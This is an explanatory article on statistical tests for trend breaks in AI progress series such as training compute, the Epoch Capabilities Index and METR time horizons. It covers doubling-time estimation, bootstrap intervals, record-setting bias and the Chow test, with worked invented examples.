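# Statistical tests for trend breaks in AI progress data and the forking-paths problem

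## What a trend break is and which AI data series are tested for one

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope, level, or both. In AI, the question of whether one has occurred comes up whenever someone claims that progress has sped up, slowed down or stalled. The evidence is usually a chart that plots some measure of each AI system against its release date, with a line through the points. If the points after a certain date leave the line, the pace seems to have changed, but it is often hard to be sure because the points are few and scattered.

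People act on these charts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit one of them with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, propose watching another for a sudden acceleration, as an early warning that AI systems have begun to automate AI research.

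### Exponential growth as a straight line

A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a million-fold in ten years. On a linear axis, where every centimetre represents the same amount, the first eight years look almost flat, and half of the total rise falls in the last six months. This makes the curve seem to take off near the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends, even though the growth rate is constant.

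On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios span equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth with doubling time T follows y = y₀ · 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, a straight line in t with slope 1/T, so a shorter doubling time means a steeper line. If the doubling time shrinks over time, the line bends upwards, and a claim of acceleration requires evidence of that bend.

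On a logarithmic scale, if every value in a series is too high by the same factor, the line moves up by a fixed distance but keeps its slope. If the factor changes over time, the line tilts or bends.

### A bend, a jump or a stray point

In an invented example, a new model is released every six months and scored on the same measure. The first six models score 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which fall exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The seventh model, in month 36, scores 128, but continuing the line would give 64.

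The seventh model may be an outlier, and the next one will be back on the line. The level may have jumped, so that every model from now on scores twice what the old line gives while growth continues at the old rate. Or the slope may have changed, so that the score now quadruples every six months. All three explanations fit the seven points and differ only in the scores they imply for models that haven't been released yet.

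| Month | Expected score if the seventh model was a stray point | Expected score if the level jumped | Expected score if the slope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| 48 | 256 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 54 | 512 | 1,024 | 8,192 |

Suppose the eighth model scores 256, which looks like a jump in level but could be measurement error. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, puts the historical error of its own scores at a factor of about two in either direction. With errors that large, a model with a true score of 128 or 512 could score 256, so the eighth score alone can't show whether the level jumped.

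As more models are released, a changed slope becomes detectable sooner than a jump in level. Two years after the seventh model, a changed slope would put new models at 32 times the old trend. A jump would keep them at twice the old trend permanently, so distinguishing it from a stray point takes several later models whose errors average out. The difference matters to forecasters because a new slope compounds, while a jump is a one-time gain.

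A case similar to the invented one arose in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, speeds up its research with its own AI. Whether the trend showed a jump or a bend depended on which data points were included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi granted that someone who looks only at the public models can make a case for a single step up at one model, Claude Mythos, with an unchanged rate otherwise. But thezvi argues that this explanation fails once the points for Anthropic's unreleased internal models are added, and that the rate itself has risen.

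### What one point is in each series

Most claims about the pace of AI lean on one of three series, and a dot means something different in each.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). Most points on a compute chart are estimates, some of them rough. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, counts only the final training run, because developers rarely report the compute they used for earlier experiments. When a paper describes the model and its training in enough detail, Epoch AI adds up the operations directly. Otherwise it works from training time and hardware. It often assumed that the chips ran at 10% of capacity, and when a paper did not name the chip, it sometimes guessed from the year of publication.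 If a run actually reached 30%, the estimate is three times too low, an error of nearly half an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, combined statistically from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. A single benchmark cannot carry a long trend. Two weak models both score 0% on it even if one is much worse, and two strong models both score near 100%. Ho and colleagues got round this by linking some 40 benchmarks of different difficulty, which let them place about 200 models on one scale; the ECI is the public index built on that approach. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score p of a model on a benchmark is

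p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the C, D and α values together from the benchmark results, and release dates play no part. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, the expected score goes from 25% at ECI 140 to 72% at ECI 150. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a shallow one, it goes from 39% to 59%.

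Analysts plot the ECI on a linear rather than logarithmic axis, which is reasonable because each added point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This follows from the formula, which implies that the odds, p/(1 − p), equal e^(α(C − D)). When Epoch AI released the index, it observed that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so a slope in points per year is meaningful only when compared with the slope in another period.

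One model can also supply several ECI dots. In an earlier Epoch AI table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 136.2 in its plain form and 139.2 when allowed to reason at length before answering. Because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, old dots can move even when nobody has retested the old models.

The third series is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then tries every task, six times over in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. In METR's original method a logistic curve links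 success to task length t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α and β are specific to one model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them.

Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, the measured human times were missing or invalid and an expert's value is used instead. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. On a logarithmic scale, such an error moves the trend line up or down but leaves it with nearly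 the same slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which could change the doubling time. This could happen if, for instance, METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler worry about using task length to measure progress. From METR's data, they estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems, and found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Models that improved at a steady pace could move quickly through the flat range and then seem to slow down, which would put a bend in the chart.

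The tasks used to measure AI progress also change from time to time. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

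### Few points, and somebody picked them

These series are samples, often small or sparse. OpenAI's 2018 compute study had about 15 points. Epoch AI's had over 120, but they were spread over seven decades. METR's original set held 33 models, 17 of which were state of the art at release, and the January 2026 revision covered 14 models, 11 of them state of the art. The ECI has more models, but a frontier trend uses only those that advanced the frontier. The points are also unevenly spaced. METR's series has only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before 2023, so each of the three has high leverage over the early slope.

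Each organisation has its own rules for which models to include. Epoch AI's compute data included "milestone" systems, which had to have historical influence, a significant improvement on the state of the art, or more than 1,000 citations. Recent papers have not had time to gather citations, so Epoch AI acknowledges making relatively subjective decisions about them. For the ECI, Epoch AI requires at least four usable results per model, meaning scores above 0.1 and below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. METR measures the models it has capacity for and warns readers not to treat its list as complete. At one point in 2026, the list lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

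The rule for which models the trend line includes matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) draws the line only through frontier models, those with a higher horizon than any before. That is sensible if the aim is to follow the best available system. But suppose the 128 in the invented series was a lucky measurement, and the eighth model then also comes in at 128, exactly on the old line. The eighth model sets no record, so the rule drops it from the chart and keeps the lucky point, even though the eighth result would have shown that the earlier one was an outlier.

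### The vocabulary of the tests

A null hypothesis is the claim of no change that a test can reject. For a trend break, it is usually that one straight line describes the whole series and deviations from it are noise. A residual is the vertical distance from a point to the fitted line, on the scale used to fit the line.

The invented series illustrates both. The best single line through all seven points has a doubling time of 5.4 months instead of 6, and the largest residual, at the seventh model, is a factor of 1.45. If measurements err by a factor of two, the data are easily compatible with the null hypothesis. However, the first two points lie above the line, the next four below it and the last above it. Fitting a straight line to a series that bends upwards produces this U-shaped pattern of residuals.

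A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often call a result statistically significant when p is below 5%. For example, when METR moved its tests to new software, it compared the task scores of five models under the old and new set-ups. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old set-up.

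A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites an estimate from METR's November report that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval excludes 1, which would mean no change, a test at the 5% level rejects an unchanged pace. The interval covers only the uncertainty included in the calculation. Epoch AI's ECI has a 90% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, which contains the true value with 90% probability if the underlying model is right.

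A confidence interval around a trend line shows the uncertainty in the line itself. The range where the next model may land is a prediction interval, which is wider because individual models scatter around the line. People looking at charts easily confuse the two, but a new model outside a shaded confidence band may be quite ordinary.

### Seen first, tested afterwards

Textbook p-values and confidence intervals assume that someone fixed the question before looking at the data. With trend breaks, people usually look at the data first. Nobody would have thought to test the invented series for a break at month 36 if the seventh model had scored 64, so the date comes from the same data used to test it. Almost any noisy series looks bent somewhere, and a test at the point where it looks most bent will be significant far more than 5% of the time, even when nothing has changed. The data can also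 influence the choice of starting point, measure and list of models. Statisticians call this the problem of forking paths.

In published work, too, researchers have noticed a possible break before testing for it. Epoch AI noticed a group of very large models that seemed to split off from the main compute trend around 2015 and 2016, then asked whether the split might be noise. Varying the threshold for what counted as large hardly changed the trend. This is a fair check on the threshold, but it doesn't show how often a split of this size would appear by chance somewhere in seventy years of data, and Epoch AI listed the finding among its more speculative ones. When OpenAI's o3 was at the frontier, Kwa and colleagues remarked that the time-horizon trend "may have accelerated since 2024". In January 2026, METR gave a separate doubling time for models since 2024. The models released after the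 remark are a real test of it, but the estimate also includes models already on the chart, which had led people to suspect a break in 2024.

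## How a doubling time is estimated and how uncertain it is

Deciding whether a doubling time has changed requires an estimate for each period, and each estimate can be rough when it rests on a few dozen scattered points. Most authors start by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the values against release date (a log-linear fit), then convert its slope into a doubling time in months.

### From slope to months

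Studies of compute usually take logarithms to base 10, so the slope b comes out in OOMs per year. One doubling raises the logarithm by log₁₀ 2 = 0.301. A line that rises by b each year needs 0.301/b years to rise that far, which gives

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / b ≈ 3.61 / b

A slope of 0.6 OOMs per year gives a doubling time of about 6 months, and a slope of 0.2 gives about 18 months. Some papers give the growth factor per year instead, which is 10^b for a slope of b OOMs per year. Fourfold growth a year means two doublings, one every 6 months.

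Rounding a small slope can change the implied doubling time a lot. In its 2022 study of compute trends, Epoch AI lists a slope of 0.2 OOMs per year and a doubling time of 21.3 months, although a slope of exactly 0.2 would give 18 months. The figures are consistent because the unrounded slope is about 0.17. Any slope from 0.15 to 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so a listed slope of 0.2 could mean a doubling time anywhere from 14 to 24 months.

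### Two endpoints or every point

The quickest estimate uses only the first and last points. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. That is about six doublings in a little under three years, or one every 5.5 months. If the GPT-4 figure is wrong by a factor of two, the estimate becomes 4.7 or 6.6 months.

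A least-squares fit uses every point. It finds the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and its slope is

b̂ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) · log yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the release date of model i, yᵢ its value and t̄ the average date. The same number comes from drawing a line from each point to the centre of the data and averaging the slopes of those lines, with each point weighted by its squared distance in time from the centre. Points at the ends therefore count far more than points in the middle. In the invented seven-model series from the previous section, the first and last models carry 64% of the weight and the middle one carries none. The fit gave a doubling time of 5.4 months, and the endpoints alone give 5.1.

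With only seven points, fitting a line is not much more precise than using just the first and last points. If the models are evenly spaced in time and each point scatters independently around the line, the endpoint estimate's error is 25% larger than the fit's for seven models, but 3.5 times as large for 72. The difference grows because the fit averages out the scatter across all the points, while the endpoint method uses only two.

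That advantage depends on the kind of noise. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's plus a constant and a random shock that stays in the series permanently. Under that model, the best estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, which equals the endpoint estimate because the values in between cancel. AI data probably contain both kinds of noise. A mistake in one compute estimate affects one point, but a company that builds a bigger computing cluster will keep using it, which affects later points too.

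### The error of the slope and the length of the window

Suppose each point follows log yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and have standard deviation σ. Putting this into the formula for b̂, the constant a cancels and leaves

b̂ = b + Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the slope, its typical distance from the true value, is

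SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

In practice σ is unknown, and analysts estimate it from the residuals.

If n models are spread evenly over a window of W years, the sum under the root is about nW²/12, and the standard error of the slope is about 3.46σ / (W√n). A shorter window raises this error because the points span less time and there are fewer of them. With r models a year, n = rW, so the error is proportional to 1/W^1.5. Halving the window therefore multiplies it by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

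The table gives an example for a hypothetical field that releases ten models a year, with a true slope of 0.6 OOMs per year and a typical scatter of half an OOM (a factor of about three). The ranges extend two standard errors on either side.

| Window | Models | Standard error (OOMs per year) | Range for the slope | Range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 80 | 0.02 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 5.6 to 6.5 months |
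| 4 years | 40 | 0.07 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 4.9 to 7.8 months |
| 2 years | 20 | 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.99 | 3.7 to 17 months |
| 1 year | 10 | 0.55 | −0.50 to 1.70 | 2.1 months or more, with no upper limit |

The doubling time is most uncertain for the most recent period, which people care about most. If it had lengthened from 6 months to 12 in the last two years of this series, the change would be hard to detect from the fit, though a fall to 3 months would usually be detectable.

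Shorter windows also give wider intervals in real data. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the part of that period since February 2022, it found 4.4-fold growth a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. These intervals correspond to doubling times of 5.5 to 6.4 months for the long window and 3.4 to 20.5 months for the short one. On a logarithmic scale, the second interval is about 9.5 times as wide as the first. Under the rule for steady arrivals it would be about 16 times as wide. The difference is probably smaller because the data include more models per year in the later years.

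If the noise were a random walk, halving the window would multiply the error by only 1.4, but adding more models inside the window would not reduce the error.

### Lopsided intervals

The doubling time is proportional to 1/b, where b is the slope, so a symmetric range for the slope gives an asymmetric range for the doubling time. A slope of 0.6 ± 0.3 gives a doubling time of 6 months, with a range of 4 to 12 months.

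The usual way to get an interval for a doubling time is to compute one for the slope and convert its two ends. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does this for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) in 40 frontier models. The doubling time is 8.9 months, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 11.6, which extends 1.7 months below the estimate and 2.7 above it. Expressed as a slope, the same result is 0.41 orders of magnitude per year, with a nearly symmetric interval from 0.31 to 0.50. The asymmetry comes from the conversion, so it doesn't mean that growth is more likely to be slower than estimated than faster.

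The conversion from slope to doubling time breaks down when the slope is near zero. A slope of 0.01 orders of magnitude per year gives a doubling time of 361 months, while a slope of −0.01 gives −361 months, which is a halving time. The two lines look almost identical on a chart, but their doubling times differ by 722 months.

In the 2022 study, for example, Epoch AI split its models by field and reported a median doubling time of 4.6 months for 13 game-playing systems, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. The systems were widely scattered, from modest projects to very expensive ones. Epoch AI computed the interval by randomly resampling the data, and the lower end is negative because compute fell over time in some of the resamples.

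The doubling-time interval makes little sense as an ordinary range. It includes one month, which would take growth of 3.6 OOMs per year, but excludes 60 months, which corresponds to a slope of 0.06. Epoch AI's interval for the slope itself runs from 0.0 to 1.1 OOMs per year, which rules out a one-month doubling time and allows a 60-month one. Converted properly, the slope interval gives a doubling time of at least 3.3 months, with no upper limit. The data from thirteen systems are therefore not enough to tell whether game-playing compute was growing at all.

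The same problem arises with other ratios whose denominator may be zero. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) builds exact confidence sets for them, extending a theorem of Edgar Fieller. Such a set need not be a single interval. If the confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.2 to 1.0 orders of magnitude per year, the matching set contains doubling times longer than 3.6 months and halving times longer than 18 months. It is simpler to report the slope and convert it only when both ends of its interval are positive.

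### Epoch AI's bootstrap, step by step

A bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies by recomputing it on many resampled copies of the data. Epoch AI first removed models with unusually low compute for their date, then applied this procedure to each period:

1. From the n models in the period, draw n at random with replacement, so that some models appear twice or more and others drop out.
2. Multiply each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. Epoch AI chose this range because two ways of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much. The factor is log-uniform, meaning that on the logarithmic axis every shift in the range is equally likely.
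3. Fit a line to the logarithms and record the slope and the doubling time.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, sort the results, and report the median together with the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

For 72 models from 2012 to 2022, with the largest ones set aside, the median was 5.7 months and the interval 4.9 to 6.7. The standard-error formula can check this. It can be rewritten in terms of R², the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for:

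SE = b̂ · √((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2))

With R² = 0.69 and n = 72, the standard error is about 0.05 OOMs per year, which gives an interval of 4.9 to 6.8 months for the doubling time. The agreement with the bootstrap interval suggests that the arithmetic is right. It also means that the bootstrap, like the formula, depends on the models being independent draws around a line.

The random factor in step 2 has a standard deviation of 0.17 OOMs. If the models already scatter by half an OOM around the line, this factor widens the interval by only about 6%.

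Resampling is more useful for exposing fits that depend on a few data points. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, compares an exponential trend with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fits slightly better (R² of 0.87 against 0.82). When both curves are refit to bootstrap resamples of the horizons, the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity varies widely, while the exponential stays stable.

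In the later compute study, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to its notable models and estimated the date of the bend from the data. The 90% interval for growth after the bend ran from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year, and the upper end means a doubling every 22 days. That absurd figure comes from a very short window after the bend. The interval for the date of the bend extended to October 2023, seven months before the data ended, and Epoch AI accepted a final segment with as few as ten models.

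### What the resamples leave out

Step 2 gives each model its own random error, so the errors largely cancel across 72 models, but errors shared by many models would not. For example, Epoch AI often assumed that chips ran at 10% of capacity. If actual use rose steadily from 10% to 30% over ten years, a true slope of 0.60 would be estimated as 0.55, and the doubling time as 6.5 months instead of 6.0. That shift is as large as the standard error for the 72 models, and adding more models would not reduce it.

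Residuals can also be correlated in time. A company may train several models on the same cluster within a year, and if one lies above the line, the others probably do too. *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 2001) explains that the fitted slope is still right on average, but its standard error is too small. Once neighbouring residuals correlate at about 0.6, the true error is more than twice the computed one. The 72 models would then give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months would widen to about 4 to 8. Kirchner also warns that correlated noise can create convincing but spurious trends and abrupt steps, which could be mistaken for trend breaks.

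The bootstrap misses this correlation because step 1 draws models one at a time. Drawing blocks of neighbouring models would keep some of it. More data also help less when the values are correlated. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) lists autocorrelation (correlation between successive values) among the factors that determine how easily a trend in environmental data can be detected, along with the size of the trend, the variability of the noise and the time span.

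Every resample starts from the same list of models. Epoch AI identified outliers by eye and then set numerical thresholds to match, and that decision stays the same in all 1,000 repetitions. The list is also biased towards published, English-language work.

Such choices can change an estimate by more than its reported uncertainty. In the later study, Epoch AI fitted the growth of frontier compute after 2018 with and without two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google DeepMind. Estimated growth was 4.2-fold a year without them, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9, and 3.3-fold with them, which is outside that interval. The interval does not include uncertainty about whether the two models should be excluded.

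### Why record-setting points are not independent

Many AI trend lines are fitted only to models that set a record at release. As the invented series showed, this rule can keep one lucky measurement and drop the later models that would have shown it was a fluke. Each point therefore depends on the points before it, and one outlier can affect the line for years. Epoch AI warned against regressing on record-setting compute budgets because outliers are likely to dominate the trend.

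The timing of records can also be dependent. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, studied independent random values with a steady upward drift added. Without drift, records occur independently. With drift, one record generally changes the chance of another, and the direction of the effect depends on the distribution of the noise. If the noise has a fixed maximum, a record tends to make another immediately afterwards less likely. If extreme values are common, records tend to cluster. In that case, two records in quick succession are weaker evidence of acceleration than they look, because clusters appear even when the drift is constant.

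In a random walk the dependence is stronger still. The step right after a record has a one-half probability of setting another, while the overall probability of a record at the hundredth step, for example, is about 6%. Wergen and colleagues note that when the drift is very large compared with the noise, almost every value is a record and the dependence vanishes. AI compute is usually far from that case, because models released in the same month can differ by several orders of magnitude.

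Counting only records can also change the slope. Suppose a field releases one model in its first year and ten in its tenth, and the typical model grows by 0.6 OOMs per year with a constant scatter of half an OOM. The best of ten models lies on average about 0.77 OOMs above the typical one, whereas a lone model lies on average at the typical level. A line through each year's best model would therefore rise by nearly 0.7 OOMs per year, a doubling time of about 5.3 months instead of 6, only because the number of releases grew.

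Resampling only the records doesn't solve this, because a resample that leaves out an outlier still lacks the models that would have been records without it. A better bootstrap would resample the full list of models and identify the records again each time. Epoch AI's later study instead defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at their release. Whether a model qualifies still depends on earlier models, but a single outlier takes up only one of the ten places.

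## Testing for a break at a date fixed in advance

Estimated doubling times can differ between two periods by chance, so a difference alone doesn't show that the trend changed. A formal test compares how well one line fits the whole series with how well two lines fit it. The simplest version tests for a break at a date chosen before looking at the data.

### Two free lines or a hinge

Segmented regression fits a separate straight line to each stretch of time. With one breakpoint c, the general equation, as *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* sets it out, is

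log y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − c)D + e

where D is 0 before c and 1 afterwards, and e is the error. The slope before the break is β₁, the jump at c is β₂, and the change in slope is β₃. With all four coefficients free, the result is the same as fitting each side on its own.

The term (t − c)D equals max(0, t − c), which stays at zero until c and then rises steadily. It is called a hinge term. Leaving out the jump gives the hinge form:

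log y = β₀ + β₁t + β₃ · max(0, t − c) + e

The hinge form requires the two lines to meet at the break date c. It therefore assumes that only the growth rate changed, as it might if developers began to raise their budgets faster at that date. Fitting two separate lines also allows a sudden change in level, for example from a new training method that improves every later model by the same factor.

In another invented series, twelve models come out three months apart, in months 3 to 36. The base-2 logarithms of the first eight scores are 0.7, 0.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 2.5, 3.9 and 3.9, and those of the last four are 6.8, 6.5, 7.6 and 8.1. An outside event puts the breakpoint at month 25.5, between the eighth and ninth models.

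| Fit | Coefficients | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 4.1 months | 4.1 months | 4.69 |
| Hinge | 3 | 4.8 months | 3.0 months | 3.75 |
| Two free lines | 4 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 1.18 |

The two free lines show a fourfold jump in scores at the break and no change in pace. The hinge doesn't allow a jump, so it can only get closer to the four high points by tilting both lines upwards, which makes the jump look like an acceleration. A year after the last model, the hinge forecasts a score nearly six times as high as the free lines do.

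If there was no jump, the hinge form estimates the change in slope more precisely because it has one fewer coefficient to fit. In this series, its standard error would be only about 14% lower. If the break fell in the middle of twelve evenly spaced models, both forms would give the same change in slope, so the hinge form would be no more precise. Two free lines are therefore the safer default unless there is a good reason to rule out a jump.

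### The Chow test

A fit with more coefficients always has a smaller sum of squared residuals, even on pure noise, so the drop from 4.69 to 1.18 needs a yardstick. The usual one comes from Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. Hansen (1992), an econometrician who reviewed such tests, traces the method back to Fisher's analysis of covariance in 1922 and credits Chow with first applying it to stability over time. The statistic is

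F = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2k)]

RSS is the sum of squared residuals from the single line, RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums from the separate lines, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points on each side, and k is the number of coefficients per line, which is 2 for a straight line. The numerator is the reduction in squared residuals per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. Without a break, both estimate that variance, so F is usually near 1.

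For the invented series, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The single line gives RSS = 4.69. The separate lines give RSS₁ = 0.82 and RSS₂ = 0.36, which add up to 1.18.
2. The numerator is (4.69 − 1.18) / 2 = 1.75.
3. The denominator has 8 + 4 − 4 = 8 degrees of freedom, so it is 1.18 / 8 = 0.1475.
4. F = 1.75 / 0.1475 = 11.9.

With 2 and 8 degrees of freedom, F exceeds 4.46 only 5% of the time when there is no break. A value of 11.9 has a p-value of 0.004, so the test rejects the single line.

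The same comparison for the hinge has one extra coefficient and 9 degrees of freedom in the denominator, which gives F = (4.69 − 3.75) / (3.75 / 9) = 2.2 and a p-value of 0.17. An analyst who chose the hinge would therefore report no significant break at the same date in the same data.

The Chow test also doesn't show which coefficient changed. Gould shows in *Computing the Chow statistic* that the test is equivalent to fitting the equation with D and its product with time, then testing whether the added coefficients are all zero. Looking at those coefficients separately is more informative about which one changed. Here the jump is two doublings and the estimated change in slope is zero, so a headline saying the test "confirms faster progress" would be wrong even though the test is significant.

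### False alarms at an honest date

The 5% error rate depends on the residuals being independent, roughly normal and equally scattered on both sides of the break. Gould points out that the Chow test checks for equal coefficients and equal variances together, though it is weak at detecting unequal variances.

Unequal scatter matters most in short series. The econometrician Toyoda found that with two small samples, even moderate differences in variance considerably change the test's real significance level, in a direction that depends on which side is noisier. Suppose the twelve-model layout has no break, but the last four models scatter twice as widely as the first eight. The denominator of F comes mostly from the eight quiet models, so the numerator averages 1.6 times the denominator and the test finds false breaks too often. If the first eight are the noisy ones, the ratio falls to about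 0.7 and the test misses real breaks. *Another Look at Chow's Test for the Equality of Two Heteroscedastic Regression* (2004) reported simulations in which the test behaved well when both samples had the same size and the unequal scatter was moderate and of the same form in each. AI series rarely split evenly, because the suspected break is usually recent.

Correlated residuals are probably a bigger problem. They make a slope's standard error too small, and they also inflate F, because the test counts each model as a separate piece of evidence. If each residual carries over half of the one before, the numerator of F in the twelve-model layout averages about 2.1 times the denominator even when the trend hasn't changed. Giles and Scott (1991), in *Some Consequences of Using the Chow Test in the Context of Autocorrelated Disturbances*, also found that the true error rate can be far from the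 stated one. Adjusting the variance estimate helps only partly. Sun and Wang (2021), in *An Asymptotically F-Distributed Chow Test in the Presence of Heteroscedasticity and Autocorrelation*, found that the adjusted test can still reject far too often with the usual chi-square thresholds. They propose a version with a better-calibrated threshold.

The choice of correlation model can also change the estimates. *Nursing workforce trends in Kazakhstan, 2003–2024* fixed its break at 2014. The number of nurses per 10,000 people grew by 2.41 a year before then and by 0.25 a year afterwards. The change in slope was nearly the same under two correlation models (−2.18 and −2.16 a year), but the estimated jump at the break was about a third smaller under one than under the other, so the study does not interpret the jump as a real effect.

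A third problem is having too few points on one side of the break date. A line fits any two points exactly, so a side with only two points adds nothing to the estimate of noise. Even four points can give an imprecise slope. In the invented series, the 95% interval for the doubling time of the four late models runs from 3.3 to 29 months. The estimated doubling time would have had to fall from 6 months to about 3.3 for the change in slope to be significant.

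Chow's paper also covers the case where the later stretch is too short to fit its own line. The analyst fits a line to the earlier points only and checks whether the later points are consistent with it. Estima, a maker of econometrics software, recommends this version for a small group of points near the end of the data. With a single new point, the test checks whether the point falls inside the line's prediction interval. For the ninth model in the invented series, the line through the first eight predicts 4.5, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 5.6. The actual value is 6.8, so the test flags it as an outlier or the start of a break.

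More data on the shorter side of the break would help, and so would better rejection thresholds. Candelon and Lütkepohl (*On the Reliability of Chow-Type Tests for Parameter Constancy in Multivariate Dynamic Models*) found that Chow-type tests on systems of several series reject the hypothesis of no break far too often when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. Bootstrap thresholds worked much better.

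### A curve that passes for a break

All the tests above compare one straight line with two. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* notes that its own method, segmented regression, assumes a straight line within each segment. If the true trend is a smooth curve, neither model is right, but two lines will follow the curve more closely than one.

Suppose twelve models again come out every three months, with no noise at all, and the logarithm of their scores follows

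log₂ y = 0.125t + 0.0417t²

with t in quarters. Growth speeds up steadily. The doubling time is 14 months at the first model and 2.7 months at the last, and it never changes suddenly. Two free lines split at month 25.5 give a doubling time of 6 months before the break and 3 months after it. The Chow test gives F = 27 and a p-value of 0.0003. The true doubling time is 3.6 months on both sides of the supposed break.

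Any date that leaves at least three models on each side, not just month 25.5, gives an F of 13 or more, well above the 5% threshold. Noise would lower these values, but when progress accelerates smoothly, almost any event in the middle of the series can still seem to have caused a break. The test could appear to confirm a break even at a date that an analyst picked at random before seeing the data.

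The mistake is also hard to catch from the residuals. They form a small U shape within each segment, but the two lines typically miss the curve by only about 12%. Errors as large as those in METR's time horizons would hide the U shape completely.

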